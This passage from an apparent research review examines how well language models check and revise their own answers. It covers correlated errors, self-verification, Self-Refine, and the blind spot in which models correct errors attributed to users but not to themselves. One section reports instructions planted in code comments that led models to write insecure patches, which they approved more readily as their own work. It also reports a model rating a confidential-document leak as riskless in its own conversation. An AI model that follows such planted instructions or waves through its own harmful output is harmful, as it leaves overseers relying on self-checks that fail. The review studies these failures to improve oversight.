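That doesn't show that the models are independent, because the method estimates each item's difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model has the same misconception, the method will record the item as difficult. It also treats each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that nearly all the models choose counts as difficulty too. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, they found almost no excess correlation. It appeared once they added models from other companies. They also prove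 that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

In the Hugging Face data, the models cluster more by developer than by accuracy or subject, which the researchers take as evidence of some real similarity. They found the HELM models too alike to tell.

The dispute matters less for estimating how many errors a critic will miss than for deciding whether to switch to a different critic. The covariance in the previous section includes both errors that coincide because a question is hard and errors that coincide because two models had similar training. A critic with different training may help if similar training causes the overlap, but it probably won't if the questions are hard for current models. In that case, the developer needs a more capable critic or a different kind of check.

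Better models reportedly make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that overlap was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole trend. Mistakes in the answer key might explain some of it, because where the key is wrong, accurate models would agree on the right answer and the benchmark would count that as a shared error.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash for past closing prices on the American stock market. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but both were wrong together over twice as often as expected by chance. The objection from difficulty applies here too, because both models know less about older dates.

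### Why self-verification seems both to improve and to fail with scale

Song and colleagues found that the benefit of self-verification grew with the compute used to train a model. This seems to contradict the finding that strong models gain least from judging themselves, but much of the conflict arises because the two studies measured different things.

*Mind the Gap* found steady growth with scale in the relative generation-verification gap, which divides the improvement from self-verification by the distance to a perfect score. This gap can grow while the absolute improvement shrinks. If self-verification takes one model from 40% to 46% and another from 90% to 92%, the absolute gap falls from 6 points to 2, but the relative gap doubles from a tenth to a fifth. The absolute gap, which is closer to verifier gain, did not grow steadily with scale. With one grading method, it fell from 5.3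 points for a Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 2.4 points for one with 72 billion.

The models were different too. Song and colleagues used only base models, which have not been through post-training, and most of their results come from older families. Lu and colleagues also saw larger gains from self-verification in older families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The before-and-after comparison of Qwen models suggests that reasoning training reduces the gain. A base model seems to have a checking ability that it doesn't use while answering, so a separate check can use it, whereas a reasoning model uses much of that ability before it gives an answer.

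Jain's widening shortfall is a third measure, the gap between what a model chose and the best it could have chosen. This gap can grow even as the model gets better at selecting, if the number of problems it solves at least once in eight attempts grows faster.

### Mathematics and remembered facts

All of these results depend heavily on the type of task. In the study by Lu and colleagues, verification helped most on Sudoku, 3SAT and the two mathematics benchmarks. It helped less on science, social science and common sense, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as generating it. Verification also helped less on matrix multiplication, although it is mathematical, because the obvious way to check a product is to calculate it again.

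Song and colleagues show the contrast within a single family by testing Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They measured the gap, which is the improvement in percentage points from selecting answers by the model's own verdicts.

| Parameters | Facts: accuracy | Facts: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
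| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The largest model answered three times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest, but was no better at telling which of its answers were right. On Sudoku, self-verification nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy. The smaller models gained nothing, even though checking a grid only means looking for repeated numbers, so a check that is simple in principle can still be too hard for a smaller model to carry out.

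Davidson and colleagues seem to disagree when it comes to facts, arguing that models often recognise a fact they can't produce, much as people can pick a name from a list without being able to recall it. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and when later trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state it before they lost the ability to confirm it. GPT 5.4 showed the same gap on real facts that appear only moderately often online. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time, but when asked to judge scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones.

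If GPT 5.4 rejected its own wrong scores as often as it rejected the altered ones, filtering its answers would raise their accuracy from 50% to 87%. Davidson and colleagues didn't test this, and the near-zero gaps on Natural Questions give a reason to doubt it. The altered scores came from the researchers, whereas a model has already found its own wrong answer plausible, so it can be good at checking other people's claims and still be poor at checking its own. More reasoning left overall accuracy at producing and verifying these facts about the same, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

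Another difference is that models tend to give different wrong answers in mathematics. Liu measured how often every model on a panel from different companies gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 AIME problems, but it happened on 0.4% of a broader set of mathematics problems, 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. When wrong answers vary, a critic that solves the problem again will usually get a different answer from a mistaken generator and so have a reason to object.

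But the difference between subjects isn't that clear, because the figure for olympiad mathematics was 4%, higher than for science. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options, so wrong answers are bound to coincide more often than when a model can write any number. The studies by Goel's and Kim's groups also used multiple-choice questions, so they may overstate how often two models would make the same mistake in open-ended work.

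Facts that change are a further problem for an internalised critic. When Davidson and colleagues trained their models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models began to state the new answer but still accepted both. If such a model gave the old answer again, its own check would probably accept it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed some signs of this on weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a wrong song for a given chart position if it had held that position a week earlier or later, compared with other wrong songs from the top ten.

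## Asking a model to revise its own answer

A critic that only accepts or rejects answers can keep a wrong answer from the user, but it can't supply a right one. The model has to write a new answer for that, and the new answer may be worse than the first. A mistaken objection does more damage when the model revises, because the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### The Self-Refine loop

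Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described the best-known procedure for revision. It needs one model, three prompts and no training.

1. The first prompt gives the model the task, and the model writes an answer.
2. The second prompt gives it the task and its latest answer, and asks for feedback. Examples in the prompt show feedback that points to a particular fault and proposes a particular change.
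3. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the feedback indicates that nothing needs fixing. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds.
4. Otherwise, the third prompt gives the model the task, all its earlier answers and the feedback on each. The model writes a new answer, and the loop returns to step 2.

For example, a model that has to add up the numbers from 1 to N may write a program that adds them one at a time. The feedback is that this is slow and should be replaced with the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the next version uses.

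Across seven tasks, the loop improved scores by about 20 percentage points on average. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25% to 75%. But on primary-school mathematics, GPT-4 rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT from 74.8% to 75.0%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, although a quarter of its answers were wrong. It must therefore have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers.

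The mathematics gains exceeded 5 points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, so the model could repair some errors that it couldn't find. The critic already has much of an independent view, because the feedback prompt contains only the task and the answer. The trouble with mathematics therefore probably comes from shared errors or a weak ability to check.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

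Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. As Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, sets out,

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × s.

Suppose a generator gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. Its critic flags 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 72 of the 900 right ones, and the model rewrites every flagged answer. If half the rewrites in each group change whether the answer is correct, the model fixes 30 wrong answers and spoils 36 right ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.4%.

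This critic is fairly good, objecting to 60% of wrong answers and only 8% of right ones. If the developer used it as a filter, 828 of the 868 accepted answers would be right, a verifier gain of 5.4 points. Revision lowers accuracy instead, because there are nine times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to fix.

At the same rates, a generator that starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would repair 120 wrong answers and spoil 24 right ones, raising its accuracy from 60% to 69.6%. Revision helps only while the initial accuracy, a, is below r / (r + s), where r is the share of wrong answers repaired and s is the share of right answers spoiled. That threshold is about 88% here.

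Zhang reports one case in which revision lowered accuracy and one in which it raised it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 122 answers and spoiled 159. It repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but accuracy fell because 89% of its answers had been right to begin with. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B also repaired 35% of its wrong answers. It spoiled 19% of its right ones, yet its accuracy rose from 17% to 43% because it had few right answers to lose.

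So a strong generator can gain little from revision even if its critic's errors are independent. Shared errors make matters worse by lowering r.

### How early results overstated the gains

Several papers in 2023 reported large improvements from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these improvements depended on checking each answer against the answer key and stopping revision once it was right. Correct answers were therefore never revised, so s was zero and accuracy could not fall.

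With the answer key, GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Random guessing with the same key would score nearly as high. Each question has five options, so a program that ruled out the wrong answer and guessed from the remaining options, up to twice, would correct half of the errors and reach about 88%.

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 fell to 38.1% after one round of revision and recovered only to 41.8% after the second. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K over two rounds, whereas with the key it had risen to 97.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking a model to find problems can itself lead it away from a good answer, especially when other options look plausible. The size of the drop depended on the prompt's wording. One round of revision took Llama-2 from 62.0% to 43.5% on GSM8K with one prompt, but only to 58.0% with another that asked it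 to verify its answer and explain.

Huang and colleagues also criticised the practice of giving a model better instructions for revising than for answering. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text using a long list of given words, and revision had raised the score from 44% to 67%. When they improved the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

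Researchers also tended to compare methods that call a model several times with a single call. On GSM8K, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 that used nine responses reached 83.0% accuracy, but a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%. Revision can therefore improve on the first answer and still be a worse use of the extra computation than voting.

The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* applied similar standards to the wider literature. It counted a test as fair only if the model had the same information and equally good instructions for its first answer. By that standard, it found no major study in which a prompted model had corrected its own answers on general tasks. Models could usually improve an answer when they had reliable feedback, so the main difficulty was producing that feedback.

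The survey allowed for exceptions where checking is much easier than answering. For instance, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately. The survey also found that self-correction worked when models used reliable outside tools or had been fine-tuned on large amounts of feedback.

### Results from later models

Since then, reinforcement learning has produced models that check their work while solving a problem, so a separate request to revise has fewer errors left to fix. Researchers have also begun to report separately how many wrong answers revision corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong.

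*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-correction methods on a benchmark called CorrectBench. Besides Self-Refine, three of the methods used no outside tools. RCI asks the model to find problems in its answer and then improve it. Chain-of-Verification has the model write questions that test its draft and answer them separately. Reflexion has it write a note about why an earlier attempt failed before it tries again. The table gives the average change across models, in percentage points.

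| Method | GSM8K | AQUA (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | CommonSenseQA | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCI | +0.5 | +5.9 | +1.4 | −3.7 | −5.3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | +5.8 | +9.9 | +18.9 | −1.4 | +4.3 |
| Self-Refine | +5.3 | +8.2 | +22.1 | +1.1 | not tested |
| Reflexion without tools | −18.8 | −12.9 | +0.7 | −16.1 | not tested |

The largest gains are the least convincing. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would get 25% right, but the models' first answers averaged only 18.6%. Something other than a lack of knowledge must have held them back, and a second prompt may have removed it. On GSM8K, a prompt to work step by step raised the score by 5.5 points without any revision, about as much as Self-Refine did. The samples were also small, at about 100 questions per benchmark.

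Tie and colleagues then tested Chain-of-Verification with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPQA, Claude repaired 32% of wrong answers and spoiled 8% of right ones. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it repaired 52% and spoiled 7%. Claude's own first-try accuracy was 32% on GPQA and 88% on HotpotQA. At those accuracies, the formula gives a gain of 19 points on GPQA and almost none on HotpotQA. However, the answers being revised came from several models, so the test partly measured how well Claude corrects other models' work.

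Models with built-in self-checking, such as DeepSeek-V3, gained little from the added methods. In a larger set of 29 open-weight models, Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. All five revision prompts in a separate BoolQ comparison lowered average accuracy across 11 models. The neutral prompt lowered it least, and forceful requests to change the answer made more additional correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

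Zhang's large gain for Llama-3.1-8B also calls for some caution. The model got only 17% of GSM8K problems right at first, but 82% in CorrectBench. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from repairing answers that the first prompt or the answer format spoiled, which is the problem Huang and colleagues identified.

A critic can also avoid harm by changing nothing. In one of Zhang's runs, OLMo-3-7B had to either keep or change each answer. It kept them all, so its accuracy stayed at 40%.

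### Self-critique compared with an external check

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects studies that tested self-critique and outside feedback on the same tasks.

| Task and model | First answers | After self-critique | With an external check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
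| Graph colouring, GPT-4 | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld, GPT-4 | 40% | 55% | 87% |

The external check did better every time, but in the first two rows, which come from Huang and colleagues, the check is the answer key, and a developer who had the key would not need the model. The other two rows are more useful because a program can check those answers without knowing the solution in advance. The tasks are graph colouring, where the model has to give connected points different colours, and Blocksworld, where it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The external verifier reported the first error in each answer to the model.

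Checking a colouring only takes a comparison of neighbouring points, yet GPT-4's self-critique spoiled at least 14 of every 16 right answers.

Newer models seem much better at revising their own answers. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on SAT, the family of logic puzzles that includes 3SAT. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any right answers wrong, and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. This is good evidence that an internalised critic can work when a task has explicit conditions that the model can test.

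The same models did less well where the conditions were less clear. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Haiku changed wrong answers to right ones on 12.75% of all questions and right answers to wrong ones on 13.25%. It had answered 35% correctly at first, so it lost more than a third of its right answers. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the five models, gained about one percentage point on these questions.

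Gains were larger on the kinds of BBEH task whose answers two AI judges had rated as easier to verify. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote or other uses of the same amount of computation, so they leave that part of the earlier criticism unanswered.

### Finding, locating and repairing an error

A model may fail to correct an answer because it doesn't notice the error, can't find the faulty step, or can't work out the right one. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, had three models attempt 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, then tested each model on these abilities separately, using its own wrong solutions.

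| Model | First-try accuracy | Errors detected | Errors repaired | Repaired after locating the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.0% | 17 of 30 | 5 of 30 (17%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 137 of 168 | 45 of 168 (27%) | 26 of 168 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 | 43 of 148 (29%) | 19 of 148 (13%) |

GPT-3.5 and Claude, the two weaker models, repaired a larger share of their errors in one attempt than DeepSeek did, but with only 30 errors from DeepSeek, this difference could easily be chance. After up to three rounds of checking and solving again, GPT-3.5 had repaired 68% of its errors, Claude 61% and DeepSeek 20%, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance.

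Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Most of GPT-3.5's classified errors were calculation mistakes, whereas most of DeepSeek's were in logic or in understanding the problem. This fits the argument that a capable generator has already removed the errors it can easily detect. But the models classified their own errors, and the reported percentages could come from as few as eight or nine classified errors per model.

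Claude repaired nearly three times as many errors as it detected. It probably did so by solving the problems again, which can produce a right answer even if the model never finds the error in the old one. GPT-3.5's high detection rate is also less impressive than it looks, because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. Testing only wrong solutions also means that the repair rates don't account for right answers that revision would have made wrong.

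GPT-3.5 and Claude repaired fewer errors when they first had to name the faulty step, although DeepSeek repaired three more. A model that names the wrong step can focus on a sound one and leave the faulty one in place. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) offers some support for this. Models that restarted from a point before the error reached the right answer two to four times as often as when they kept text containing the error. Larger models located their errors more precisely.

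### Recovering from an inserted error

Models can also correct themselves in the middle of an answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), seven models began solving mathematics problems. After about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), another model changed a detail in the text, such as a number or an operation. The original model then continued as if it had written everything itself, without being prompted to look for a mistake.

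In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered text used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated the overtime rate with 1.5, then corrected the multiplier to the 1.2 given in the problem.

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 solved 89.3% of GSM8K problems after such changes, compared with 96.4% without them. Llama 3.3 70B, which its developer does not present as a reasoning model, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. So the ability varies greatly, but some models have much of it even without a separate critique step. It may also depend on how familiar the text is. The reasoning model QwQ solved 66.4% of the problems when it continued its own altered opening, but only 24.0% when another model had written the opening.

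These results are less encouraging for a model's own mistakes, because an inserted error usually conflicts with what the model would have written. If Llama would use 1.2 in 99 of 100 attempts, the inserted 1.5 conflicts with both the problem and the model's own tendencies. Rechecking the step will probably produce 1.2 and expose the mismatch.

Now suppose a model misunderstands how overtime works and makes the same mistake in 90 of 100 attempts. A fresh attempt will usually repeat the mistake, and the agreement will seem to confirm the wrong answer. The model may be just as careful in both cases, but only in the first can it reliably tell that something is wrong.

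Some of a model's own errors resemble inserted ones, because models usually choose each token partly at random and so occasionally write something they would rarely write again. Recovery from inserted errors is good evidence that a model can catch these slips, but much weaker evidence that it can catch errors that are on-policy in the stronger sense that the model would probably repeat them.

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted errors may have been unusually easy to correct. They propose inserting wrong steps that the model itself assigns a high probability. They couldn't run this test because the online services they used to access the models didn't provide those probabilities.

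## How judgment changes when the model is shown as the author

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's own turn begins. Researchers who control this text can put the same wrong answer in the user's turn in one run and in the model's turn in another, and change nothing else. The model has the same weights and evidence both times, so if it corrects the error only when the user seems to have made it, it had the knowledge to correct it in both runs.

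Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this with 14 open-weight models that had no reasoning mode or had it switched off. In the simplest case, the question was what 1 + 1 equals and the inserted answer was 3. The model explained that the answer is 2 when the 3 was in the user's turn, but when the 3 was in its own turn, it ended the turn there without correcting it.

The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 primary-school mathematics problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 worked into the solution, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models really made. Accuracy is the share of runs in which the model still reaches the right final answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

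blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

The measure is 0 if where the error is placed makes no difference and 1 if the model corrects only the user's errors. The table gives average accuracy across the 14 models.

| Problems | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
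| Primary-school mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could usually correct the error within their own turn. But every answer in the benchmark was wrong, so these figures don't measure whether "Wait" would also make models change right answers to wrong ones.

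The error's placement also affects both who seems to have made it and what the model has to do next. If the error is in the user's turn, the model has to start a new turn and write a full reply, but if it is in the model's own turn, the answer may already look finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two effects, and therefore makes claims about conversational role rather than authorship.

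In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) kept a wrong claim in the model's own reasoning and asked for an audit in the same words in every run. In some runs they also added an identical copy of the claim as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. Models openly rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the copy was added, a significant rise in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. In one set of logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the wrong claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so 93% of the time when a user message repeated it.

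Some of that rise may come from the repetition, since the comparison runs contained the claim only once. Each combination also had only 30 problems. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so the copy mostly made errors visible and did little to improve the final answers. That matters much more to an overseer who reads the transcript than to a user who sees only the result.

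### Errors the model really made

The models had not made any of these errors themselves, so Tsui also collected errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and not corrected, and showed each model its own errors in the user's turn. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

With the error in the user's turn, Qwen2.5-7B overcame 89.5% of the inserted mistakes in primary-school mathematics and 57.6% of other models' mistakes in the harder set. It overcame only 6.4% of 172 mistakes of its own. Part of the gap comes from differences in the problems, because many of its own mistakes were on olympiad questions. Without those questions, it overcame 12.5% of its own mistakes, though only 64 remained.

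If a model leaves 100 errors in its answers, presenting them as someone else's leads it to correct between 4 and 11 of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that the model had the knowledge to catch. However, the figure may slightly overestimate the effect of showing the model as the author. The comparison figure is zero by construction, because Tsui selected errors that the model had failed to correct, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck, whoever seems to have made the first.

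The cause of the other 89 to 96 errors is unclear. The model may lack the knowledge to solve the problem. It may have a misconception that it would apply again, as the models in the medical-image study usually did. It may detect the error but fail to correct it, which counts as a failure in this test. Or it may have the knowledge but need a better prompt to use it. Shared knowledge probably accounts for most of these errors, at least for small models on difficult mathematics, but this test can't establish that. It does show that the 64.5% figure doesn't predict how many real errors a change of context would fix.

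### Causes in training data and inside the network

Tsui's explanation for the blind spot starts with fine-tuning examples. People who write or choose example answers prefer polished ones, so few examples contain a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in eight datasets. In the five ordinary instruction datasets, the median example had none, and at least 95% had no more than one. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

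To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that contained corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces weren't about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics, which suggests it had learned a habit rather than new knowledge.

The 76.0% slightly overstates the benefit of the training, because the formula also counts getting worse at correcting users as an improvement. On primary-school mathematics, accuracy with errors in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but accuracy with errors in the user's turn fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The blind spot fell from 97% to 35%, but would have fallen only to 44% if accuracy with errors in the user's turn had stayed the same.

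Models with a reasoning mode allow a cleaner comparison, because switching the mode on doesn't change the weights. Averaged over the three sets of problems, Qwen3-32B overcame 4.5% of errors in its own turn with reasoning off, 79.3% with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning on. Reasoning models in general had small blind spots, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own turn.

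Tsui also looked for the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of the error in both placements. The average difference between them gives a direction in activation space that corresponds to whose turn the error is in. Tsui then left the error in the model's own turn and pushed the activations along that direction, towards their values when the error is in the user's turn.

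The strongest push raised Llama's accuracy on primary-school mathematics from 1.9% to 31.4%, about half its accuracy when the error really is in the user's turn. A push of the same size in a random direction gave 2.8%. Since the text was identical, this is good evidence that the network's internal record of the speaker affects whether it corrects an error. But "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way. The experiment also used only inserted errors and two small models.

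### Ratings of a model's own code

Many internalised critics rate finished work and don't have to repair it. Khullar and colleagues studied this case with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They call the effect self-attribution bias: a model rates the same text more favourably when the context presents it as the model's own. (Self-preference is different, because it involves a choice or comparison between different texts.)

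In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct, from 0 to 10. The projects' own tests determined which patches worked. The models gave their ratings in the same turn as the patch, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new context with the patch in the user's turn.

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. A perfect rater scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. For patches by GPT-5, AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. The ratings therefore put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a new context,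 and about 11 in 100 in the same turn.

AUROC fell because GPT-5's ratings of failing patches rose more than its ratings of working ones, which no choice of pass mark can undo. If GPT-5 had instead added two points to every rating, the order of the patches and the AUROC would have stayed the same, and a developer could have corrected for the leniency by raising the pass mark by two points.

Other tests involved security. Khullar and colleagues planted instructions in code comments that led models to write insecure patches, then asked the models whether to approve them. In one comparison, approval was five times as likely when the patch appeared as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context but 0 in its own conversation. Large differences in the opposite direction were five to ten times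 rarer.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it rated the security of its code did not consistently reduce the bias. This seems at odds with the small blind spots of Tsui's reasoning models, but those models were still working on an answer when they encountered the error, whereas Claude was rating an answer it had already finished.

A new context restored nearly everything in the GPT-5 test, whereas Tsui's small models corrected at most 11% of their errors with one. GPT-5 only had to suspect that a patch was faulty, while Tsui's models had to give the right answer. GPT-5 is also far more capable than a model with 8 billion parameters. Its score of 0.99 is very high for a model that predicts test results by reading code, so the failing patches may have had fairly obvious faults. With subtler faults, shared errors would probably cause more of the loss, and a new context would help less.

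### Why fixed examples overrate self-checking

Developers usually test a critic by having it rate patches with known results, most of them written by people or other models. Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches in the two formats that present a patch as the rater's own work, and AUROC was 0.99 in both.

A developer who ran only that test would conclude that a question at the end of the conversation works as well as a new context and costs less. In use, however, the critic rates patches it wrote itself. Suppose the developer sets a pass mark that stops 95% of the faulty patches in the test. The critic's own faulty patches get higher ratings, so more than 5% of them will pass. A test on fixed examples also doesn't measure the covariance between the generator's errors and the critic's misses, so it can overestimate an internalised critic for both reasons.

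Khullar and colleagues had each model rate its own patches and those of every other model, and found inflated ratings mainly when models rated their own. The format alone therefore can't explain the bias in coding. The researchers suspect that models recognise their own work, but did not identify how. Ratings also shifted in 200 computer-use scenarios that the models had not produced, so a test with fixed material can sometimes detect the effect. On simpler questions with fixed texts, the effect was weaker and its direction varied between models.

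### Stated labels and implied authorship

Khullar and colleagues tested the effect of stating authorship outright. They had models rate insecure patches in a new context, with a note attributing the patches to the model itself, a note attributing them to another model, or no note. A given model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of 10 across these three conditions. Placing a patch in the model's own earlier turn had a much larger effect.

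*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), seems to contradict this. They had ten models each choose 20 elements for a story from a list of 200 sentences. The models wrote no text of their own, so a judge had no writing style to recognise. The same ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. A label described each selection as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and half the labels were false.

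Judges rated selections 0.43 points higher when they were labelled "own" than when they were labelled "other", and the actual source of the selection made no detectable difference. All ten judges rated "own" selections higher. Compared with their ratings of unlabelled selections, six judges rated "own" work higher and "other" work lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly did only the first, GPT-5.5 clearly did only the second, and Llama 4 Maverick rated both lower.

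The effect sizes in the studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.43 points is 7% of the range of a 1-to-7 scale, and half a point is 5% of a 0-to-10 scale. Chae and colleagues compared the two labels across 4,800 ratings, which is enough to detect a small shift. Khullar and colleagues compared the effect of labels with the effect of placement, which made the label effect look negligible.

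The tasks probably matter too. A judge can find the fault in an insecure patch, but no fact settles how original a list of story elements is, so a label can influence that rating more. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall rating by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It raised the ratings for novelty and excitement but lowered the one for feasibility by 0.1, so the label doesn't simply make judges more lenient.

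A model may also stick to a factual answer that it can see in its own earlier turn. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model and let it choose again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when the researchers hid it.

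Some of the changes in the second case are due to chance, since a model that answers afresh will sometimes choose differently. The comparison also can't show whether another model's answer in the same place would have had the same effect. When the researchers blanked out the advice too, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. But Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma gave opposing advice more weight than a correct calculation of the odds would justify, so it did not simply stick to its answers.

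Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no effect on a task that is easy to check. Four models wrote texts under instructions such as using only capital letters. A program identified drafts that broke an instruction and confirmed that a small edit would fix it. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family did so in a new conversation.

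Models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts, and other models rejected 20.4% of those edits. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to 2.7. An earlier pilot with stated labels also found little difference. Models accepted 44.3% of edits to drafts labelled as their own and 43.5% of edits to drafts labelled as another model's.

This result doesn't show that self-checking is reliable in general. The comparison is rough because the outside judges rejected between 9% and 44% of edits, depending on whose drafts they judged. More importantly, the edit already showed where the fault was, while the coding models had to find it themselves. Apparent authorship may matter least when someone else has located the problem and the check is mechanical, and most when the judge has little evidence to use. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies differ in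 their models, measures and tasks.

### Leniency after an earlier correction

A critic's context can also contain its previous reviews. In August 2026, a Chinese news report drew attention to this: 科技行者's *让AI"改完自己的作业"之后，它审查别人时会变得更宽容* (roughly, "After AI corrects its own homework, it becomes more lenient when it reviews others"). The report is based on Mazaheri and Mazaheri's *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), but its headline is misleading about what the models had corrected.

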